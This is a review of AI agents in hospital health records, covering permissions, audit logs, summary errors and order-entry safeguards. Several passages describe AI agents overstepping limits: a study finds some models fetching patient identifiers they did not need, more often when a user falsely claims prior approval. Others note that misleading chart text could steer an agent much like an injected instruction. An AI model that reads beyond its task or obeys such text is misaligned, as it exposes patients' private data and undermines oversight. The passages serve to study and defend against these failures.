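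The same design tracks what an agent has already done in a session. This is one way to govern a whole sequence of actions, as Roberts and Kowalczyk recommend. For example, if an agent had just cancelled two potassium orders, the system could ask a pharmacist before allowing a third cancellation.

For a medication order, a useful audit trail would record at least:

- the agent, its version and the clinician it was working for
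- the chart entries it read, and when it read them
- the order it proposed, and the order that the clinician signed
- any requests that the EHR refused

Recording the version helps show whether a run of mistakes began with a vendor's update. Keeping both the proposed and the signed order lets the hospital measure how often doctors correct the agent. Tallam and Salfeld-Nebgen also recommend tamper-evident logs. In Salfeld-Nebgen's version, each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of earlier ones, so altering an old entry creates a visible mismatch. Such a log helps investigators after an error, but it cannot stop a wrong dose from reaching the patient.

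### Permissions for one task at a time

Most accounts come with every permission their owner might need. A nurse who can chart vital signs has that permission all day, including while reading a discharge letter. An agent could instead get permissions for a single task and lose them when the task ends. To prepare a potassium order, for example, it needs to read one patient's results and medication list and create one draft, but it does not need to send messages or open other charts.

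*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this idea with 600 written tasks from an invented company, each labeled with which of 15 permissions it required. The system first limited an agent to the permissions its department might need. A small language model then read the task description and predicted which of those permissions the agent needed for that task. Noyan trained the model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

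Noyan compared the system with giving an agent all 15 permissions, counting the riskiest permissions three times as heavily as the least risky. Department limits alone removed 27.9% of this weighted exposure, and adding the task-by-task predictions removed 84.4%. This suggests that permissions based only on a job role leave agents with far more access than they usually need.

However, the 84.4% includes permissions that the system removed by mistake. In 21% of the test tasks, the agent lost at least one permission it needed. Noyan also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, which removed at least one needed permission in only 11% of tasks but granted unnecessary permissions more often. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for practical use: fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a needed permission, and precision (the share of granted permissions that were needed, averaged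 across permission types) should be at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any reported setting.

The predictions also depend on an accurate task description. If an attacker or a misleading passage in a document changes it, the model may grant too much access. Noyan tried adding fixed rules that ban dangerous combinations of permissions, but these had no measurable benefit while the prediction model was working. When the model was bypassed, the rules reduced exposure by 11.5–13.6% in three departments but also blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

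Asking the user about each permission would avoid some of these mistakes, but it takes up the user's time. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found none that fully combined low user effort, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement. They also tried five commercial agents, which tended either to interrupt users with frequent requests or to leave the decision to an AI reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. Earlier research they cite found that people overwhelmed by prompts often grant too much access, which is a serious concern on a busy ward.

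Health record standards are moving towards narrower permissions too. *SMART Permission Tickets*, a draft, describes tickets that can limit a program to particular record types and operations. But Noyan's figures may not hold in a hospital, where a missing permission can itself cause harm. If an agent lost access to kidney results but could still read potassium levels and write draft orders, it might propose a full dose of potassium for a patient whose kidneys cannot clear it. A hospital could prevent this by having the agent stop and alert a clinician whenever it lacks a result needed for the dosing decision.

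## What can AI agents do inside patient records at the end of 2026?

By December 2026, many hospitals use AI that reads charts and drafts notes, and Epic and Oracle sell tools that prepare orders for a doctor to sign. A smaller group of agents books appointments and messages patients more independently. Hospitals still require a clinician to sign an agent's drug order before it takes effect. However, *Physicians react to White House AI push*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that Utah is trying out AI prescribing with the Trump administration's support.

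PHTI, an institute that evaluates health technology, classified most commercial clinical AI as assistive or semi-autonomous, its two least independent categories, in *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (February 2026). Most public information about newer products comes from the companies that sell them or from hospitals that helped build them.

### Reading and summarising charts

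OpenAI's connection to Epic, launched in September 2026, is the clearest case of read-only access. A clinician can ask ChatGPT for a patient's recent medications and results, or for what has changed since the last visit. The connection can't update the record, place orders or message patients, and OpenAI tells clinicians to check the chart themselves. OpenAI calls the connection "currently" read-only, so this may change. UCSF Health in San Francisco is the pilot partner, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources*.

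Epic also sells its own summaries, which over 300 health organisations use. Hospitals can build further agents with Agent Factory, an Epic platform that requires no programming. At ECU Health in North Carolina, one Epic agent summarises charts for nurses who arrange transfers, and another prepares summaries for discharge planning. At Advocate Health, an agent reads a patient's history, medications and progress notes, then writes a summary for the pharmacist verifying medication orders, according to HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026).

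The Advocate agent can't change an order, but its summaries now influence the pharmacist's review, one of the main checks on orders. If a doctor signs a full dose of potassium for a patient with failing kidneys and the summary omits the kidney failure, a pharmacist who relies on the summary could approve the dose even though the chart shows it is unsafe. A hospital could reduce this risk by showing the latest kidney results directly from the record beside the summary.

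### Drafting notes and orders

Epic released AI Charting in February 2026. It listens to the visit, drafts the clinician's note and queues orders based on the conversation (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*). Epic reported that by August the tool, under the name Chart with Art, was live in more than 70 specialties and 11 health systems had a version for bedside nurses (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*, 2026).

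Oracle Health extended its Clinical AI Agent in the same way, also in February. The agent drafts orders for laboratory tests, imaging, new and refilled prescriptions, follow-up appointments and referrals, and a physician reviews and approves them. It uses the patient's past orders, the physician's favourite orders and the organisation's preferences to fill in each order, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*.

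Microsoft's tool can do less. *Manage orders in DAX Copilot for Epic* calls the tool's order suggestions "memory aids", and users can't create orders in the tab that lists them. A clinician can copy the text of a suggestion and use it to search for the right order in the EHR. If the hospital has set up a closer connection between the tool and the EHR, the EHR matches each suggestion to orders it already offers, and the clinician completes one.

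In all three products a clinician has the final say, but what the clinician has to check varies. A doctor who says "potassium, 30 milliequivalents by mouth" has made the decision, and the software only records it. If the doctor says only "let's get that potassium up", the dose is still undecided, and software that draws on past orders might propose the doctor's usual one. Because that dose looks familiar, the doctor may not notice when it is wrong for the patient.

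Conversation is an imperfect source of orders for other reasons too. Doctors mention tests that they then decide against, and Microsoft advises them to speak "with intent to place an order". Doctors also forget to mention orders that a patient needs. In McGreevey's fatal potassium case, the resident never ordered magnesium, and a tool that only turns speech into orders would not have drafted that order.

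### Booking appointments and messaging patients

Agents have more freedom with administrative work. At Advocate, they handle parts of infusion scheduling and send patients messages through MyChart, Epic's patient portal. HLTH describes Advocate's agents as autonomous but doesn't specify whether staff approve each message. Epic's *Newsweek Explores Agentic AI in Healthcare* gives other examples, including contacting patients after missed appointments and scheduling laboratory work.

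Amazon expanded its Connect Health agents in November. They now manage incoming patient calls independently, day and night, and can complete several tasks in one call, according to *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026). The tasks include appointments, prescription refills and portal passwords, and the service integrates with Epic, according to *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access* (Pennic, 2026). Oracle plans for its agents to organise appointments and manage waiting lists.

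An agent that books an appointment while the patient is on the phone is writing without staff sign-off, the fourth level of access. The patient provides some protection because they can object to a wrong date, but they may not know why a date matters. For an infusion patient, rescheduling also changes the treatment. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the example of an agent that moves an appointment without accounting for why it was urgent.

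Similarly, an agent that takes a patient's refill request is passing a message to the clinic, while one that approves the request is prescribing. A hospital that buys a "refill agent" should find out which of these it does and who signs the prescription.

### What the companies have published about errors

Companies have published far more about time saved than about mistakes. The main figures all come from a seller or a user of the product:

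| Product | Published result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Epic connection | Physicians rated 99.1% of responses safe | OpenAI |
| ECU's transfer summaries | No hallucinations since launch | ECU Health |
| Epic's visit summaries | 68% of surveyed users said that summaries with outside records showed them information they would otherwise have missed | Epic |
| Oracle's Clinical AI Agent | More than 200,000 physician hours saved | Oracle |

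OpenAI's figure is the most informative of these. It comes from 4,363 ratings across 27 uses, such as reviewing medications and preparing handoffs, so physicians did not rate the response safe in about 39 cases. If the same rate held in a hospital that ran 1,000 summaries a day, about nine a day would be unsafe. The physicians in the evaluation knew their job was to judge the answers, and a doctor between patients may be less careful.

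ECU's claim of no hallucinations is harder to interpret without knowing how many summaries staff checked, and how thoroughly. If they had checked 300 and found no hallucinations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, because the usual 95% upper limit when no errors are found is roughly 3 divided by the number checked. The claim also covers only what the software made up, so a summary that omits a serious allergy could pass. ECU shortened its discharge summaries soon after launch because users found them too long. Users preferred the shorter version, but shorter summaries can leave out more, so a change like this calls for another round of checks.

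Even the benefits are a little unclear. HLTH credits ECU Health's transfer agent with saving about 20 hours of chart review a week, but Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* attributes the same saving to the summaries for discharge rounds.

None of these results shows how often a drafted order has the wrong drug or dose, the number a hospital would most want before giving an agent more authority. Hospitals could measure it from an audit trail that keeps both the agent's draft and the doctor's final version of each order, but public accounts give little detail on logging. OpenAI lists audit logs among its controls, but Microsoft's instructions and the press reports on Epic's and Oracle's launches don't explain whether the original draft is kept after a doctor edits it.

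### What hospitals allow

UCHealth in Colorado uses AI agents for scheduling, billing and administrative documents, according to *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026), Awesome Capital's repost of a Becker's Hospital Review article. The article describes the controls on these agents as "full audit logs", "no access to ordering" and "an immediate kill switch". Richard Zane, UCHealth's chief medical and innovation officer, said AI can "prebuild orders", but a clinician must click to accept them. "Humans still sign every order and note … for now," he said.

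Zane plans for agents to start in a "shadow-like mode" and gain autonomy once they prove accurate. In a shadow trial, software typically makes recommendations that nobody acts on, and staff compare them with what clinicians did. This is a sensible way to find errors without putting patients at risk, though the article gives no threshold for "accurate". Zane attributes today's limits to regulation, liability and culture rather than to what the models can do. If he is right, a change in the law could loosen those limits without new evidence on safety.

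Other hospitals make a similar distinction between clinical and administrative work. Yale New Haven Health requires "human-in-the-loop for all clinical decision and diagnostic support tools", but lets administrative models that pass its benchmarks "execute autonomously with periodic audits". Hoag Health System in California had not deployed any agents by April. Its chief digital officer, Kathy Azeez-Narain, said that for anything that influences care, "the physician owns that outcome". These are executives' remarks to a reporter, and a hospital's written rules may be more detailed or less strict.

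UCLA Health's *Note on Agentic AI Tools*, a notice to staff, bans agents that operate a person's computer, such as OpenClaw, and calls the access they need "inherently dangerous". Mayo Clinic reviews and approves every clinical AI application before use, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Digital Health Frontier Column*.

Some organisations are moving towards reviewing AI agents' actions after they happen. Healthmonix, a vendor, reports on its blog *Beneath the Waterline* that Karandeep Singh, UC San Diego Health's chief health AI officer, describes an arrangement called "on the loop", in which AI acts within set bounds and a clinician checks afterwards. As with a nurse's standing order, the check may come too late to prevent harm.

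### Agents that nobody approved

A hospital can't enforce its policy on an agent that its IT department doesn't know about. In a 2026 survey of 250 US healthcare leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy, 72% reported that staff deploy AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. The research firm Vanson Bourne ran the survey for Imprivata, which sells access management software and has launched a product for managing AI agents' identities, so it gains if hospitals worry about this problem.

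TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026) overstates the survey result. Brinsa points out that respondents were reporting that unapproved deployment happens at least occasionally, not that 72% of deployments are unauthorised. The question also covered AI tools in general, and an unapproved chatbot that tidies up emails is a smaller problem than an agent that edits charts. Brinsa adds that the survey report omits its response rate and recruitment method, and ends with a product pitch.

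About 28% of respondents said their organisation already had agents in production, and another 44% said theirs was running pilots, figures that *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) also reported. In clinical work, 35% ran agents under a clinician's delegated identity, 16% used service accounts, and 46% used both. Delegated identities create the same problem as scribes typing under a physician's login, unless the log also identifies the agent.

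In 2024, an unapproved AI note-taker joined an Ontario hospital's online meeting through the calendar of a physician who had left 15 months earlier. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the results to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The tool had no connection to the health record. An agent that kept a former employee's record access could do more damage, so a hospital should cancel agents' permissions when it closes the account of the person they work for.

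### Epic's plans for routine visits and outside agents

In October 2026, Epic was exploring AI agents for routine visits, partly to reduce delays in getting appointments (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). Ochsner Health and five other physicians already use a less ambitious version, called an "Ergo Visit". Epic's patient-facing assistant talks to the patient beforehand, and its clinical assistant helps turn the conversation and the chart into a list of topics for the doctor, who still conducts the visit. Routine blood pressure appointments often end with an order for a new prescription or a blood test, so if an agent ran them, Epic and its customers would have to decide who signs those orders.

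Epic's Connectors feature, announced on 21 October, lets Epic's agents retrieve information and perform tasks in other companies' applications, according to *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026). Only early adopters have Agent Factory, which is due for wide release in 2027.

Outside agents should also be able to connect to Epic in 2027 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI software to reach outside data and tools. An Epic executive announced this in November but did not specify which clinical functions the agents could use (Deans, 2026, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*). Those functions matter more than the choice of protocol because they determine what an agent can do in a record. If Epic offers only searches, outside agents will only be able to read. If it offers a function that signs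 orders, each hospital will have to decide whether to switch it on.

Brendan Keeler, an interoperability specialist who spoke at the same event, expects any limits Epic sets on its functions to apply to the protocol too. He also noted that developers sometimes have their software operate the screens when a function is missing, so withholding an ordering function would not by itself stop an agent from placing orders.

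## Is read-only access safe?

An agent with read-only access to a chart cannot place or cancel orders or delete a recorded allergy, but it can still expose private information or mislead a doctor who relies on its answer. It can also act outside the record if the hospital has connected it to email or other software.

### How much may an agent read?

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, generally requires hospitals to limit their use and sharing of patient information to the "minimum necessary" for the purpose. An agent that checks insurance details, for example, shouldn't need psychiatric notes. But the rule does not apply when a provider requests information to treat a patient, according to the federal health department's guidance, *Minimum Necessary Requirement*. Within a hospital, written policies must set out which staff need which kinds of information, but the hospital doesn't have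 to review each use, and the policies can give doctors and nurses access to the whole record as needed.

An agent working for a treating doctor can therefore probably read far more than any one question requires without breaking this rule. This matters more for agents than for people, because people rarely have time to read a whole chart, while an agent might read one in a minute.

Hospitals can add a "break-the-glass" control to sensitive charts, such as those of their own employees. To open one, the user must enter extra login details and a specific reason, according to AMA's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?*. At Vanderbilt Health, using this control automatically triggers a detailed audit to confirm that the user had a clinical or service relationship with the patient.

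Emergency access can become routine, though. In Norway, staff used a similar control to open about half of 100,000 patient records, according to a study cited in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*. Audits also work partly because people fear the consequences. HIPAA Journal describes a study of employees who had looked at records without authorisation. Of those who got an email warning, 2% did it again, compared with 40% of those who didn't. Such warnings would not deter a language model, which can also write a plausible reason for opening any chart. It would be safer to block agents from using emergency access and have them ask a clinician to use it instead.

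### Lookups that never show up in the answer

In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) tested whether medical agents fetch personal details they don't need. They gave five models access to 100 synthetic patient records through three tools. Two tools returned clinical information without identifiers. The third returned names, addresses, social security numbers and similar details, and its description included an instruction to use it only when the task required them. Five of the nine tasks, such as staging kidney disease or checking for drug interactions, did not require these details.

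The researchers planted unique fake identifiers in the records, then searched each final answer for them. They counted it as "silent access" when an agent fetched the identifiers but included none in its answer. Across 374,000 trials, they varied the privacy instructions and the wording of the request. Some requests were plain, while others pressed the agent to look further, for instance by claiming that someone had already approved every lookup.

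The table covers the tasks that needed no identifiers. Its figures are averages across three levels of privacy instruction, from none to a strict hospital policy, and exclude a fourth condition in which agents were told to gather everything.

| Model | Fetched identifiers | Fetched them silently |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% |
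| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

When the user claimed prior approval, DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-OSS fetched identifiers in 43–76% of trials, compared with 0.3–1.3% for a plain request. Under the strict policy, plain requests led to no silent access, but pressing ones still led to some. These rates depend heavily on the mix of requests, so they don't estimate how often such access would happen on a ward.

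The lookups were "silent" in that the answers didn't mention them. This doesn't mean that the agent was hiding anything, because a good answer about kidney function has no reason to include the patient's address. But a hospital that reviews only the answers would miss these lookups, which is one more reason to log what the agent reads. The extra information also had no clear benefit, as answers were about equally complete with and without it.

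Lee and colleagues also tried screening lookups before they ran. They asked a model to allow or block each of the 5,188 lookups that DeepSeek had proposed under the strict policy.

| Screener | Unneeded lookups allowed | Needed lookups blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, judging its own | 12 of 1,356 | 48 of 3,832 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 1,356 | 22 of 3,832 |

Both screeners did very well, and the separate model did better. However, the researchers gave the screeners the rule they themselves had used to decide which lookups were necessary, and a hospital will rarely have a rule that clear. If the hospital knows the task in advance, it can withhold the identity tool from agents that don't need it.

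The study counted only identifiers, most of which a treating doctor already knows. It would not have counted an agent reading about an old psychiatric admission to answer a question about diabetes, though many patients would mind that more. Real notes also mix names with clinical details, so a hospital can't separate them as neatly as the researchers did.

### The bot in the Ontario meeting

A note-taking bot in a 2024 meeting at an Ontario hospital leaked patients' details simply by listening and sending email. *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, 2025) reports that a physician had used his personal email address for meeting invitations, against hospital policy, and that the organiser did not remove him when he left the hospital. When he later installed the transcription tool Otter.ai on his own device, it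 found the old invitation and joined the meeting.

The transcript included patients' names, diagnoses and treatment. Staff discovered the recording only when the tool emailed them a summary. Of the 65 people on the recipient list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it. The hospital told the physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not respond. The commissioner's office recommended that the hospital ask Otter.ai directly to delete it, and that meeting hosts approve each participant before discussing patients.

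Permission to send messages deserves the same scrutiny as permission to write, even for a tool that never changes the chart. A hospital can correct a wrong chart entry, but it may never know whether it has recovered every copy of an email.

### How a summary can lead to a wrong order

A read-only agent can also affect treatment through the doctor who reads its summary. In a test of Epic's chart summaries at UC San Diego, a cardiology note described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe", but the summary called it moderate. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues warned in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026) that such an error could lead a physician to mismanage the patient's condition. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, an AI summary attributed an increase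 in a patient's diabetes drug to worsening control of the disease. In fact, the patient had tolerated the lower dose, and the repeat blood test had not been done. A doctor who believed the summary might prescribe more medication without evidence that the diabetes had worsened.

Summaries seem to omit information more often than they include invented information. The UC San Diego physicians commented on 147 summaries. Of their comments, 46 were about missing information and 5 were about hallucinations or other errors. The tool used a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could handle only a few notes at a time, so some of those omissions may no longer occur.

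Newer systems still leave things out. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a 10-week pilot in which physicians gave feedback on 100 AI-written summaries. They reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. One summary included a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but omitted that the treatment course was already complete and the tablets were to prevent a different infection. The physician thought this could cause moderate harm, while independent reviewers saw no risk.

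In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) searched for omissions more systematically. They trained a model on 5,000 Stanford admissions to predict which facts doctors include in their summaries, then used it to find facts missing from 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two clinicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions in each summary. On average, at least one clinician considered 5.6 of the ten clinically meaningful, and both agreed on 2.8. In 24 of the 25 summaries, they agreed on at least one.

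The difference from the pilot's 25% is probably due largely to how hard people looked, though the models and tasks differed too. Doctors giving feedback during a shift report the omissions they happen to notice, whereas Lin's reviewers worked from a list of suspected omissions. The list included no decoys to test the reviewers, so it may have made them too willing to agree. Even so, a low rate of reported omissions is weak evidence that summaries are complete.

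AI summaries also still contain fabrications. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) estimated that summaries from ChatEHR, Stanford's in-house tool, contained an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 statements that contradicted the record. Their method checks each claim in a summary against the chart, so it cannot detect omissions.

Some errors also matter more than others. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026), an agent answered 469 questions about patients with a blood cancer. It made errors on 12.2% of them, close to the 13.6% on which the experts disagreed with each other. But a senior specialist judged 33 of the agent's 57 errors clinically significant (7.0% of all questions), compared with 12 of the experts' 64 disagreements (2.6%). The comparison is rough,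 because two experts can disagree without either being wrong, but it shows why an overall error rate can make an agent look safer than it is.

Doctors' own summaries are imperfect too. In the primary care comparison, raters preferred the AI's version in 25 of 70 cases, and one clinician's summary had a significant omission. A read-only agent could therefore improve care overall and still cause some wrong orders.

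### Can another model find what is missing?

Screening worked well for unnecessary lookups because each lookup gave the screener something to judge, which an omission does not. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave AI checkers pairs of notes from medical consultations, one correct and one with a single error. Across eight designs, the checkers scored the flawed note lower in 79–94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50–63% when it was a missing fact. Chance would give 50%.

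The checkers improved when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a summary is safe because a second model has checked it.

### What OpenAI's 99.1% does and doesn't show

OpenAI's safety figure for its Epic connection is good evidence that physicians rarely saw an obviously dangerous answer. With 4,363 ratings, chance alone is unlikely to explain such a high score. It is harder to know what the physicians were rating.

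OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) does not define "safe" or explain whether the physicians compared each answer with the full chart. A physician who saw only a fluent summary could easily call it safe without knowing that it left out an allergy. OpenAI also reports no comparison with doctors' own summaries, so the figure can't show whether the tool makes care safer.

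The average could also hide a use with much worse results. If OpenAI spread the ratings evenly over the 27 uses, each use got about 160. In the most extreme case, the 39 or so ratings that were not "safe" would all be for a single use, such as medication review, and would make up about 24% of its ratings. This is unlikely, but a hospital should ask for the results for each use before relying on the average. It should also run its own test, in which reviewers read the chart first and then check whether the summary includes the facts that would change an order.

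### Misleading text in the record

A language model receives both instructions and documents as text, and can confuse the two. Charts contain text from many people, including messages from patients and letters from outside clinics. Some of this text could mislead an agent, whether or not anyone intended it to. For example, an agent could mistake an old note that reads "increase potassium and recheck tomorrow" for a current instruction.

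Lee and colleagues did not test misleading text inside records, so their rates don't measure this risk. But some of the models they tested accepted a user's unsupported claim of approval, so there is little reason to expect those models to be more likely to reject a similar claim in a document.

The damage depends on what else the agent can do. If it can only read and answer, the result is a bad answer, which a clinician may catch. If it can also send messages, it could pass private information to the wrong person. If it can write, it could change an order, and the wrong entry might then mislead the next person or agent who opens the chart.

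Whether read-only access is safe may depend on permissions outside the EHR. OpenAI's Epic connection cannot message patients, but the same ChatGPT workspace can connect to Slack, Google Drive and Salesforce. A hospital should check whether an agent that has just read a chart can post or save anything through those connections, and block such actions if it can. The hospital could also use separate agents for reading and sending, but this helps only if a person or a fixed rule checks what passes between them.

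### What read-only access prevents

Read-only access prevents an agent from changing the record directly. Its errors can't activate a drug order or remove an allergy from the chart unless someone else acts. This holds only if the agent's token or account enforces the limit. In Lee's study, a strict written policy reduced unnecessary lookups but didn't eliminate them, so instructing an agent not to write is a poor substitute for blocking its write access.

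A read-only agent can still leak private information, and a faulty summary can still lead to a wrong order, especially since clinicians often miss errors in AI drafts. After a wrong order, the chart may show only the doctor's signed order and not the summary that contributed to it. A hospital's audit trail should therefore include each summary that a clinician opens. Otherwise, investigators could blame the doctor alone and judge the agent safer than it was.

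## How well do order entry safeguards stop wrong orders?

An agent's orders pass through safeguards that hospitals built for doctors. Software compares each order with the chart, a pharmacist reviews it, and a nurse may scan a bar code before giving the drug. These safeguards stop many errors but miss a large share of dangerous orders. Some of the safeguards are designed to catch mistakes by a person who had the right order in mind but clicked on the wrong thing, and language models often make other kinds of mistakes.

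### Allergy, interaction and dose checks

Researchers classify most checks of allergies, drug interactions and doses as basic. Advanced checks also use laboratory results, diagnoses or the patient's age. For example, an advanced check could warn that 30 mEq of potassium, an ordinary dose, is dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys.

Most evidence on how often these checks work comes from a test described in *Factsheet* (2026) by Leapfrog Group, an employers' organisation that rates US hospitals. Staff enter invented patients into the hospital's own software. A prescriber then enters dangerous orders for them, along with some harmless ones to identify systems that warn about everything. Almost all the dangerous orders come from real cases in which patients were hurt or died. The score is the percentage of dangerous orders that trigger the right warning.

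*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) covers ten years of test results from 2,314 hospitals. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, when about a third of the dangerous test orders still produced no warning. Allergy checks caught 98.4% in 2018, but checks against the patient's diagnoses caught only 33.2%. The test was voluntary, and the hospitals that took it were probably more interested in safety than the rest.

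Newer figures are less complete. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) puts recent compliance with basic good practice at about 75%. It also cites 2024 scores from two health systems, ranging from 69% to 93% across 17 hospitals in one and from 26% to 89% across 16 in the other. TechTarget reports that 90% of hospitals met Leapfrog's order entry standard in 2025, up from 66% in 2018, but a hospital can meet that standard when its software flags only 60% of the test errors.

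Co and colleagues also investigated why the scores are so low. They tested Medi-Span, a commercial drug database that supplies the rules behind many hospitals' warnings, with every alert switched on. They compared the results with those of hospitals that used the same database.

| Type of check | Medi-Span with every alert on | Average hospital, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Route, such as by mouth or by vein | 50% | 95.3% |
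| Single dose | 100% | 80.6% |
| Interaction | 100% | 78.0% |
| Duplicate treatment | 100% | 75.0% |
| Diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Age | 100% | 22.0% |
| Overall | 94% | 65.7% |

The hospitals' low scores therefore come mostly from how they set up the software. The brand of EHR explained only about 0.1% of the variation between them. Two of the five researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span, and that company benefits if its customers' settings are blamed. Hospitals have a good reason to switch alerts off, because keeping every alert on would interrupt doctors constantly. Still, in the average hospital, 19% of the test orders that could have killed a patient produced no warning, which is hard to justify as a way to spare doctors interruptions.

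Hospitals with better scores seem to provide safer care. Classen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which hospitals had four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every 5% increase in score. Hospitals that score well may also be careful in other ways, so the checks may not account for the whole difference. The test also counts a warning as a success, even though clinicians override most warnings in practice.

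### What happened when hospitals introduced order entry

The best-known evidence for order entry is *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention* (1998), a study by David Bates and colleagues at a large teaching hospital in Boston. They counted serious medication errors that reached patients on six units, before and after doctors began ordering by computer. The rate fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.86 per 1,000 patient-days.

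Most of that decline was in errors that could have hurt someone but did not, which fell from 5.99 to 0.98. Preventable injuries fell by only 17%, from 4.69 to 3.88, which could easily be due to chance. The study therefore does not support TechTarget's statement that order entry can reduce harm from prescribing errors by more than half. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a later study of hospitalised children in which serious errors also fell but injuries did not. Dosing errors, the most common kind in children, did not fall either.

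Order entry also creates errors. For *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (2005), Ross Koppel and colleagues surveyed 261 junior doctors at a teaching hospital, interviewed staff and watched them work. They identified 22 types of error that the system made more likely. For instance, doctors mistook a display of what the pharmacy stocked for a guide to the usual dose. If the pharmacy stocks potassium in 10 mEq tablets, a doctor could read "10 mEq" on the list as the recommended dose, and so could an agent.

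Critics pointed out that Koppel had studied an ageing system at a single hospital, which later replaced it. The study also relied on what doctors reported and did not count injured patients. But its main point doesn't depend on the software's age, as the split screens in McGreevey's potassium case show.

*Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) reports on 1,942 children transferred to a Pittsburgh children's hospital for specialised care. In the 13 months before the hospital introduced order entry, 39 of 1,394 died (2.80%). In the five months afterwards, 36 of 548 died (6.57%). After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups, the odds of death were still more than three times as high with order entry.

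The hospital had introduced the system in six days. According to Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005), the researchers suggested that giving drugs through the new system took longer. Such a delay could be fatal for a very sick child even if every order was correct.

*Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) found no change in deaths during the 13 months after another children's intensive care unit installed the same system. The unit's leaders had first worked with the Pittsburgh hospital to learn what went wrong there. They prepared order sets to make ordering faster, kept a way to get emergency drugs without the computer, and stressed that doctors and nurses should still talk face to face.

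Christopher Longhurst and colleagues then reported a fall in deaths at a third children's hospital, Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford. The hospital's *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010) puts the fall at 20% over 18 months and notes that other improvements in care may have contributed. The estimate was also imprecise, with a plausible range from about 1% to 40%.

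All three mortality studies compared one period with another, so none can isolate the effect of the software. Together they suggest that the way the hospital introduced the system is a more likely explanation for the Pittsburgh deaths than computer ordering itself. A hospital that adds an agent should keep a fast route for emergency orders, as Del Beccaro's unit did, and that route should not depend on the agent or its approval queue.

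### Duplicate orders, order sets and defaults

A duplicate check looks for an existing order for the same or a similar drug. *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*, an analysis of 2,522 medication errors, lists duplicate orders, wrong doses and orders that never reached the right place among the most common problems. Classen and colleagues suggest that some hospitals may rely on pharmacists to catch duplicates. But the test orders come from real cases in which patients were harmed even though a pharmacist had reviewed the order.

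Agents could create duplicate orders in a way doctors rarely do. Suppose an agent sends a potassium order and the connection drops before the EHR confirms it. If the agent sends the order again, the patient may have two. If each order carried a unique number, the EHR could prevent this by refusing to process the same number twice. This would work even if the hospital had turned off its duplicate warnings.

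Order sets and defaults work earlier, by making the right order the easiest one to choose. *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool* reports a randomised user test that compared current practice with a tool that tailored its options to the patient and the reason for treatment. Prescribers made errors in 34 of 120 orders with current practice and in 8 of 120 with the tool. This is some encouraging evidence for order sets and defaults, but the test was small and used simulated cases, and busy doctors may use the tool less carefully.

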